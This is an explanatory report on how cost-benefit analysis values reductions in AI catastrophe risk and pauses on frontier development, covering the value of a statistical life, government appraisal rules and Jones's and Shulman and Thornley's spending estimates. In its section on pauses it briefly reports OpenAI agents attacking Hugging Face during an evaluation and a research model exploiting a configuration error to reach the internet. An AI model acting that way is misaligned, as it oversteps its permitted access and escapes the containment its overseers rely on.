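# Valuing AI risk reduction and a pause on frontier development in cost-benefit analysis

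## What does it mean to put a value on AI safety or on a pause?

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for comparing policies. An analyst lists each policy's gains and losses for the people it affects, converts them to one unit, usually money, and compares the totals. Governments have used it for decades on matters such as road safety and air pollution. More recently, some economists have applied it to the chance of an AI catastrophe, in which advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Researchers disagree widely about how probable that is. An analyst can begin without settling the dispute, but first has to define exactly what benefit society would get.

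### Money or time

There are two quite different ways to reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe. A government or company can spend money on safety research, security or outside testing, which lowers the probability slightly while AI development continues at its usual speed. Or developers can pause, deliberately halting or delaying the training or release of the most capable systems and using the interval to make those systems safer. A pause also lowers the probability if it works, but its main downside is lost time.

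The time gained by a pause is harder to value than a research grant. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who accepts that forecast has to count some deaths among the costs of a delay, along with lost income and, for a company or country that pauses alone, a lost lead. The benefits of a delay also depend on when it happens. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He thinks a slowdown of the same length would be very valuable now.

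In symbols, let V be the value of avoiding the catastrophe and Δp the cut in its probability. Spending C dollars is worthwhile if

Δp × V > C

and a pause of length T is worthwhile if

Δp(T) × V > D(T)

where D(T) is the value of everything that arrives later, or never, because of the pause.

Both conditions depend on the change in the probability of catastrophe, not its level. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent but is sure that no policy would change it should pay nothing for safety, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent and thinks a modest programme would halve it might pay a lot. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) criticises people who treat the odds as fixed. In his view, the choices of developers and governments largely set them. That is a claim about Δp, and much of the disagreement over pauses is also about Δp.

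### Paying, accepting and compensating

Economists mostly estimate V, C and D from what people would give up. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. A cyclist who would buy a safer helmet at $60 but not at $61 has a WTP of $60 for the extra protection. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for bearing a harm or forgoing a benefit. If a tenant would accept $800, but no less, to let a builder drill outside the flat for a month, the tenant's WTA is $800. WTP and WTA can be very different for the same harm.

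Nearly every policy leaves somebody worse off, so cost-benefit analysis also needs a rule for adding one person's gain to another person's loss. The usual rule is the compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Suppose commuters would pay $12 million for the time a bypass saves them, and the people who live beside it would need $5 million to accept the noise. The bypass passes with a net gain of $7 million, even if the residents receive nothing.

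Many critics dislike that last part, and AI is an awkward case because nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Any payment would have to come beforehand, while people face only a risk, so the analyst needs to put a price on that risk.

### The value of a statistical life

The standard price is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Take 10,000 people who each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and suppose that each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the payment prevents one death. The VSL is therefore $10 million. For a single person the same figure comes from dividing the payment by the risk:

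$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

None of the 10,000 people has offered to pay $10 million, and none could name in advance the person whom the payment would save. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture at the University of Tasmania, uses a 1-in-1,000 risk to make the same point, that the VSL values small reductions in risk and is not the market price of a unique life.

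Economists estimate how people trade money against the risk of death in two ways. The first is to study wages. If two jobs are alike in skill, hours and comfort, but one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a fatal accident and pays $1,000 more a year, the workers who take it have revealed a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. In practice no two jobs match this closely, so researchers use statistical methods to separate the premium for danger from everything else that affects pay. They also have to assume that workers know the risks. Strictly, a wage premium is money that people accept for bearing a risk, but for risks this small, economists usually treat it as equal to what people would pay to remove the risk. The second way is to survey people about how much they would pay to reduce a risk. Surveys can cover people who don't have dangerous jobs and can describe the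 risk precisely, but respondents don't have to spend real money, and many of them offer nearly the same sum for a large cut in risk as for a small one.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reports that US government agencies routinely use values of around $10 million or more, and cites the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, also gives $10 million as the general federal figure for health, safety and environmental rules.

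Jones then applies the VSL to AI. A person with a VSL of $10 million who faces a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe would pay $100,000 (1 per cent of $10 million) to eliminate that risk. This is more than annual output per head in the United States, which he puts at about $85,000. Jones does not find this absurd, because the $85,000 covers only one year and the payment protects perhaps forty remaining years of life.

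Still, applying the value of a statistical life (VSL) to a 1 per cent risk of death is a long extrapolation. Logging is among the deadliest American occupations, and it kills roughly one worker in a thousand each year, so a 1 per cent risk is about ten times higher than even the wage evidence from logging covers. Multiplying the VSL by the size of the risk must also fail at some point, because at a 100 per cent risk it implies that an ordinary earner would pay $10 million, and people cannot pay more than they have or can borrow. The VSL is most reliable for tiny changes in risk, so it suits an AI safety programme that lowers the probability of catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point much better than one that removes the whole danger.

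### Counting welfare instead of dollars

Willingness to pay rises with income. A surgeon who values life no more highly than a cleaner does may still pay fifty times as much for the same cut in risk, because she has more money. Some analysts therefore count welfare directly instead.

In health care, the usual unit is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year of life multiplied by a weight for health. A weight of 1 means full health, and 0 means a state no better than death. An operation that gives a patient ten years at a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5 yields three QALYs, whether the patient is rich or poor.

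Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) suit the analysis of a pause rather well, because both the benefits and the harms of a pause include effects on people's lives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a one-year pause delays new treatments and patients lose 10 million QALYs as a result. Suppose also that the 8 billion people now alive have an average of 40 QALYs ahead of them, so a catastrophe that killed everyone would lose 320 billion. The pause then breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 32,000. This calculation leaves out effects other than health, such as lost wages or a rival's gain in power. To include them, an analyst needs an exchange rate between QALYs and money.

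A broader approach counts wellbeing of every kind. The Australian Treasury lecture uses a standard formula for it:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, and u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from it. The term e^(−ρt) discounts later wellbeing at rate ρ, and E averages over possible futures. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. The formula covers both safety spending and a pause. Safety spending lowers consumption now and makes S_t more likely to stay at 1. A pause also makes survival more likely, but it postpones the growth in consumption that AI would bring. To convert the result to dollars, an analyst divides it by the wellbeing that one more dollar of consumption would add today. Jones does this and values the remaining life of an average American at about 180 times a year's consumption.

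### The rules governments use

The main American text is Circular A-4, guidance for federal agencies on how to analyse their regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, first issued it in 2003. Cordes (2026), one of eight experts whom OMB invited to review the draft revision, writes that by 2023 research had moved on enough to justify a substantial update. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) dates the new text to 9 November 2023; the revised circular was to apply to proposed rules from March 2024 and to all remaining final rules from January 2025. ExecutiveGov lists changes to discounting, the distribution of effects among groups, the geographical scope of an analysis and the treatment of effects without a money value.

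On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 revision and reinstate the 2003 text. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, treats the 2023 version as rescinded but notes that OMB had not rescinded the closely related Circular A-94, which covers federal spending. If that is still so, a US federal programme of safety research falls under the newer guidance, while a regulation forcing companies to pause falls under the older.

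The difference is clearest in the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future benefits. Under the 2003 circular, agencies use 3 and 7 per cent; the 2023 revision had lowered the default to 2 per cent. A benefit of $1 million fifty years from now is worth about $372,000 today at 2 per cent, $228,000 at 3 per cent and $34,000 at 7 per cent. The choice of rate matters less for a catastrophe that might come within ten years, but it almost entirely determines how much weight the analysis gives to people who would have lived a century later.

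British officials work from the UK government's *The Green Book* (5 February 2026 edition), which is mandatory for departments that propose significant public spending and also applies to the appraisal of regulations. Officials first describe "business as usual", the outcome they expect if the government does nothing. They then put costs and benefits into pounds where they can, discount them, and subtract the costs from the benefits to get the net present social value. They list separately whatever they cannot put into pounds. The ratio of benefits to costs does not decide the matter by itself, and HM Treasury promised in *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* to make clear that a ratio below one is not automatically poor value for money.

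Two of these provisions matter most for AI. The first is about whose losses count. The Green Book defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, who are under 1 per cent of the world's population. If a British policy lowered a worldwide risk, analysts would count fewer than one in a hundred of the lives it protected.

The second is the switching value, the level that a key assumption would have to reach to reverse the conclusion. It is useful when nobody knows the true figure. Take an American regulation that costs $5 billion. At a VSL of $10 million, it has to prevent 500 expected deaths to break even. If the catastrophe would kill the whole population of about 340 million, the regulation has to cut its probability by roughly 1.5 in a million. Nobody can measure a change that small, but an official can ask whether the regulation plausibly achieves it, which is an easier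 question than how likely the catastrophe is.

### What people mean by a pause

No government has applied these rules to a pause. The pauses of 2026 were decisions by companies, which are not required to produce a cost-benefit analysis. Those pauses also differ so much in scope that a single monetary value for "a pause" would mean little.

The shortest pauses followed security failures at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July, a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped again. The second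 pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which quotes the company's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. OpenAI later said that the September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

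No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls even six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research runs continue, which recovers part of the lost time, and that the company may extend the delay if security is not good enough by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI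 guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

The essay that announced this delay also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei uses "pause" to mean something larger than what his company is doing. In September he had written that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, and he insisted that pacing does not mean halting training. He wants slower progress under common rules, first among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, worldwide. A cost-benefit analysis of this proposal would count most of the benefits of AI as delayed by a year or two at most.

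OpenAI's proposal from the same day does not specify how long a delay would last. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to Business Standard, developers would put safeguards in place before their systems cross each successive threshold. Under such a rule, the delay would last as long as the safeguards take, which could be anywhere from no time to decades.

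Others want much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a purely domestic slowdown would not provide enough time. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would favour resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

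The widest proposal is a ban on developing superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The ban is narrower in one respect than Lifland's pause, because less capable AI could keep improving, so much of the medical benefit might still arrive. But it has no end date, so an analyst cannot work out D(T) without guessing when, if ever, scientists would agree.

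## How much is a small cut in the risk of AI catastrophe worth?

Jones estimates that an American would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. Few policies could remove the whole risk. At the same rate, a policy that lowered it by a hundredth of a percentage point, a change too small for anyone to observe, would be worth $1,000 per person. For a population of 340 million, that comes to about $340 billion, a little over 1 per cent of US GDP.

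To decide how much to spend, a government also needs to know how much each dollar lowers the risk. Jones built his 2025 model to combine that effect with the value of lowering the risk. As a shortcut, he spreads the $100,000 over the years before the danger arrives, which gives 5 to 10 per cent of income a year for one or two decades. He then scales this down to allow for spending that is less than fully effective, and the model is meant to calculate by how much.

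### Jones's model

One person stands for the whole population. She has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period lasting T years there is a single chance, δ(x), that everyone dies. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth V, which she discounts by a factor β because it lies in the future. She chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

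where u(c) is the wellbeing she gets from consumption. One more dollar of safety spending costs her u′(c), the wellbeing from the last dollar she would have consumed. It lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and each unit of risk she avoids is worth βV. She should keep spending until the cost and the benefit are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

Economists call this the first-order condition. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) · c turns it into something easier to use:

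s / (1 − s) = η × δ × βV / (u′(c) · c)

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left side is safety spending relative to consumption. On the right, η is the effectiveness of spending, or the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent. δ is the risk itself, and the last term is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption.

Jones starts with numbers that he considers low. For η he takes 0.01, so that 1 per cent more spending would turn a 1 per cent risk into a 0.9999 per cent risk. He sets δ at 1 per cent. The value of life is his usual 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000 a head). The product is

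0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP could be optimal.

The effectiveness of spending changes with the amount, though, so for the full model Jones needs a curve rather than a single number. He uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−αx)

The risk is δ₀ with no spending and falls to (1 − φ)δ₀ with unlimited spending. The parameter α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones derives α from a more intuitive number, ξ, which is the share of the removable risk, φδ₀, that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

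| Input | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk with no safety spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that money could ever remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of life | In years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| T | Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
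| θ | How fast an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises | 2 | fixed |
| β | Discount factor for each year | 0.99 | fixed |

Together, φ and ξ imply that spending a year's US output, about $30 trillion, would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Jones intends this seemingly pessimistic assumption to be cautious. He also lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million, because a 40-year-old with 40 years ahead of her will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. After discounting, this is worth about 120 years of consumption. With θ at 2, an extra dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, which keeps the optimal share from approaching 100 per cent of income.

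### The amounts that come out

At the baseline, the optimum is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, several times what most rich countries spend on defence. This would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
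| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
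| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

In the rows on effectiveness, the optimal budget falls whether spending works worse or better than in the baseline. If it works worse, safety is poor value for money. If it works better, a smaller programme removes most of the removable risk, so further spending would achieve little. A large optimal budget is therefore a sign of middling effectiveness, and a government that discovered a cheap and reliable safety technique should end up spending less.

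All of these figures exclude future generations. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present one, the optimum rises to 29.5 per cent.

Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges above. The average optimum was 8.1 per cent of GDP. In 65.1 per cent of runs the optimum was at least 1 per cent of GDP, and in 33.1 per cent it was zero. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent and the share of runs at zero fell to 12.8 per cent.

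The 65.1 per cent figure depends on ranges that Jones chose himself and on his assumption that every value within them is equally likely, so it can't be read as the probability that heavy spending is worthwhile. He assumes, for instance, that spending a year's GDP is as likely to remove 90 per cent of the removable risk as 10 per cent. Somebody who finds the high values far-fetched would give them less weight and get a different distribution of results from the same model.

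### When the right amount is zero

If even the first dollar costs more than it brings in, the best budget is nothing. Jones derives an approximate test for this. Let WTP be what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. The optimum is zero if

ξ × T × WTP < 1

and at the baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, comfortably above the line. If spending were five times less effective, or money could remove a fifth as much of the risk, the left side would be 0.6 and the optimum would be zero. The same happens if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

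This test counts the benefit of T years of spending but the cost of only one year, a problem that affects all of Jones's yearly figures. T is in the formula because ten years of spending reduce the risk by more than one year does, but ten years also cost ten times as much. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. Giving up a share s of income for T years costs T × s years of income, but the first-order condition includes only s.

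The baseline result shows the mismatch. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. Jones calculates that people would pay only 0.6 years of GDP to eliminate *all* of the removable risk, and this programme eliminates two-thirds of it. The programme costs about $47 trillion and lowers each American's risk by a third of a percentage point, which prevents about 1.1 million expected deaths. That is over $40 million per expected death prevented, four times the VSL that the model started from.

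Counting every year's cost multiplies u′(c) by T in the first-order condition. When T is 10, this has the same effect on the optimum as dividing the risk by ten. The baseline optimum then falls to zero, as Jones finds for a 0.1 per cent risk, and the 8.3 per cent that he reports for a 0.5 per cent risk becomes the optimum for a 5 per cent risk. That is still an enormous budget, and 5 per cent is not an unusual estimate of the risk. It is at the low end of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, though critics dispute the survey. In the simulations, where T is never below 5, the share of runs with an optimum of zero would rise well above a third.

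Most people have taken a more modest figure than 15.8 per cent from the paper. The book-chapter version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), says that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios. Spending 1 per cent for ten years costs about $3 trillion, so at a VSL of $10 million it has to lower the risk to Americans by about 0.09 percentage points to break even. On the baseline curve it lowers the risk by a little over 0.03 points. It therefore breaks even only if the risk is about three times as high as Jones's baseline or safety spending is about three times as effective, and neither seems outlandish.

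A smaller version of the 1.8 per cent lower bound also holds. It is $1,000 a person for the whole period, or $100 a person each year for a decade, which comes to about $34 billion a year for the United States.

### What does a dollar of safety work buy?

Jones has no data behind ξ and probably could not have found any, since nobody has observed how research spending changes the probability of a catastrophe. In the slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari (2023) praises the boldness and transparency of Jones's paper but puts two question marks over the 0.01 in the short calculation. (The slides' printed date must be wrong, because they respond to the 2025 paper.) A tenfold error in the 0.01 would produce a tenfold error in the answer.

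Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also doubts that safety spending can be treated separately from AI development, because most proposed safety measures would also change how fast AI develops. Jones's model holds income fixed apart from safety spending, so it leaves out the income that would be lost if a safety measure slowed growth. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) links safety and development more closely. In its model, developers build up safety knowledge with the same computing power that they use to advance the frontier, and the main unknown is how productive safety research is.

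The shape of Jones's curve may matter as much as its level. On the baseline curve, the first dollar is only about 1.4 times as effective as the average dollar in a budget of $30 trillion. Returns usually fall faster in real research programmes, because funders take the most promising projects first and only so many people can do the work. If returns fall much more steeply than Jones assumes, the first few billion dollars could be an excellent buy even though spending 15.8 per cent of GDP would be mostly waste. But if researchers have no workable approach to controlling superhuman systems, the first few billion might buy almost nothing, and some safety research might even help developers build dangerous systems sooner.

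*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the more basic objection that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. That is a fair description, but anyone who thinks a misaligned system might leave people alone can enter a lower δ₀ without changing the model, and Jones's own range for δ₀ goes down to zero.

### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones supports his large numbers by pointing to Covid-19, which killed around 0.3 per cent of Americans. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. He argues that if a country will give up that much over a 0.3 per cent risk, a comparable sacrifice over AI may be reasonable. In 2020 he and two colleagues calculated that Americans should be willing to pay 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic that would kill 0.44 per cent of them.

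The comparison is decent evidence that people give up a lot of income when they fear death, but it is a much weaker guide to how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount, and that the pandemic was short. The 0.3 per cent is also the wrong number to compare with the lost output, because it counts the people who died despite the precautions, not the deaths the precautions prevented.

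People who stayed at home in April 2020 also knew that they were lowering their own chance of infection that same week. Individuals have no similar way to lower their own risk from AI, and a taxpayer who funds safety research has to trust that it works and that other countries don't undo it. Lashkari similarly says that the deaths and costs of Covid-19 were clear, while the danger from AI is more speculative and the nature of the investment less clear. He suggests climate change as another parallel and puts the share of US spending that goes to mitigating or preventing it at roughly 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. Climate change has more predictable trends and more concrete disasters than AI does, so if anything one would expect governments to find that spending easier to justify.

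### A package for the US government

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley price a particular list of measures, so they don't need a curve. Their chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection about the moral importance of the far future, but they aim to show that a government can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes even if it places no value on the far future.

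They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take estimates for the next hundred years mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. A given American would have a 5/9 chance of dying in a catastrophe that killed 5 billion of 9 billion people, so the risk to each American is about 1 per cent a decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car crash. All of these estimates are open to dispute, and AI accounts for more than half of the total risk.

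Their package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that would monitor wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures, and research on AI safety and governance. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion over ten years, and they round this up to $400 billion. They then assume that the package would lower the probability of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The sum runs as follows:

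- A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
- At $7 million each, the lowest VSL that the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes, with benefits about 1.6 times its costs. Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to make the test hard to pass. They regard 0.5 points as a better estimate of the effect, which puts the ratio above 5. If the VSL is also set at $11.8 million and the discount rate at 3 per cent, the ratio is over 20. They also try a more conservative method, valuing each quality-adjusted life year at $100,000. The 0.1-point cut is then worth $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At the older American benchmark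 of $50,000, the package as a whole would fail unless its effect were larger.

The package's effect on the risk is the only input they don't derive from evidence. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This assumption is twenty times as generous as Jones's baseline, on which $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, though many readers will accept it as modest for a programme of this size. The two analyses use similar values for a life and a similar level of risk, so their estimated returns differ mainly because they use different guesses about how much spending reduces the risk.

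The package also provides little information about AI in particular. Only about $10 billion of the $400 billion is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley don't divide the 0.1 points among the three dangers. On their most cautious assumptions, the AI spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

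They think their method would not justify almost unlimited spending, because each safety measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. In their example, which uses invented numbers, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that it destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and wastewater monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever one the government adds second removes only 0.25. The same reasoning applies to AI if, for example, better security and alignment research protect against the same failures.

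### People in poorer countries

Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, as a US agency normally would, but an AI catastrophe would kill people everywhere. An analyst who wants a global total has to decide how to value lives in countries where people earn much less than Americans.

The usual method is to scale the VSL by income, using an income elasticity, which is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent. Lashkari's slides give a range of about 0.5 to 1, drawn from several earlier studies. The VSL is proportional to income if the elasticity is 1, and to the square root of income if it is 0.5, in which case it falls more slowly than income does. The table starts from an American VSL of $10 million and income of $86,000 per person.

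| Income per head | VSL, elasticity 1 | VSL, elasticity 0.5 | Value per person of a 0.01-point cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $86,000 | $10 million | $10 million | $1,000 |
| $21,500 | $2.5 million | $5 million | $250 to $500 |
| $8,600 | $1 million | $3.2 million | $100 to $320 |

People in the poorest of these countries would pay far fewer dollars than Americans for the same protection. They would pay the same share of their income as Americans if the elasticity is 1, and about three times that share if it is 0.5.

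Jones's model doesn't help here. According to the formula in Lashkari's slides, the elasticity is at least θ, which Jones sets at 2. The VSL in a country with a tenth of US income would then be $100,000 or less, far below anything in the table. Jones applies the model only to the United States, where the choice of θ matters much less.

Scaling the VSL to income greatly reduces the world total. If everyone had the American VSL, lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $8 trillion to the world's 8 billion people. If the VSL instead rises in proportion to income (an elasticity of 1), and world output is about $110 trillion, the figure is around $1.3 trillion. That is still almost four times the value to Americans alone, which is why Shulman and Thornley argue that a coalition of countries could reasonably fund measures too expensive for the United States to fund by itself.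 Their example is a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

Many people find the scaled total offensive, because it counts the death of one American as equal to the deaths of ten people who earn a tenth as much. The scaling is easier to defend when a government is deciding how much of its citizens' money to spend on their safety than when a rich country is deciding how much foreigners' lives matter. A poor country that used the American figure for its own safety spending would have to take the money from food or clinics. An analyst can correct for the scaling with a distributional weight, a multiplier that makes a dollar count for more when it goes to someone worse off. If the elasticity is 1 and the weight is inversely proportional to income, the two adjustments cancel and every life counts equally again.

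### What people actually spend

Shulman and Thornley's estimate that the world spends under $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI is badly out of date. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of charitable funders by the grant-making platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November, lists donations totaling about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total, and the OpenAI Foundation for $250 million.

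Those totals are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient describes its $1 billion as funding for catastrophic risks, which may include some work on dangers other than AI. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but has yet to publish a list. More importantly, the bulletin covers philanthropy and leaves out governments' and AI companies' own spending.

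Company spending may well be larger than all of the philanthropy, but the companies don't disclose it. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column in Mint, reports that the leading developers declined to give staffing figures. At the columnist's request, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai used public profiles to estimate that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low, and Anthropic said that all its main teams do safety work. Even an accurate headcount would leave out the cost of computing power, which can be a large part of an AI research budget.

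For comparison, The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026) reports a McKinsey estimate that investors will put $769 billion into AI infrastructure and model architectures this year. That is more than $400 for every dollar in Manifund's total. Gilson quotes Jones as saying that he can't name the right amount to spend on safety, but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP would be over $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes a lower figure, about $100 billion a year, as straightforward to justify.

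The table shows how much each budget would have to cut the risk for one year's spending to pay for itself. The calculation counts only the lives of 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, and ignores any delay before the benefit arrives.

| Yearly budget | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $1.85 billion (philanthropy in 2026) | 1 in 1.8 million |
| $34 billion (Jones's lower bound, spread over ten years) | 1 in 100,000 |
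| $100 billion (Jones's slides) | 1 in 34,000 |
| $310 billion (1 per cent of US GDP) | 1 in 11,000 |

On Jones's baseline curve, $1.85 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 4.7 million. Even the current philanthropic budget therefore fails the test if only American lives count, though it passes if lives in the rest of the world are also counted, at values scaled to income. If the money is as effective as Shulman and Thornley's more cautious assumption implies for their package, it lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 390,000, nearly five times the reduction needed to pass.

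## How much risk would the benefits of advanced AI justify?

Jones's spending model and Shulman and Thornley's package both leave out the benefits of AI if nothing goes wrong. Anyone who counted only the danger would never build the technology, so a full analysis must also consider how much danger the benefits would justify. The simplest way to study this is to assume a choice between building advanced AI, with some probability of catastrophe, and never building it. Governments have other options, including waiting, but this simplification makes it easier to see which benefits can outweigh a risk of extinction.

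### Growth against a yearly chance of extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. The figures below come from his 2023 working paper of the same title. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, about five times the long-run American rate, but adds a yearly chance δ that everyone dies. Society decides how many years, T, to run it and then switches it off for good. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and nothing grows without the AI. Society chooses T to maximise

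e^(−δT) × u(c₀ · e^(gT))

The first term is the probability of surviving T years of AI. The second is the wellbeing that survivors get from their higher consumption, where g is the growth rate and death has a wellbeing of zero.

One more year of AI costs a probability δ of losing everything and raises consumption by a fraction g. It is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) < g

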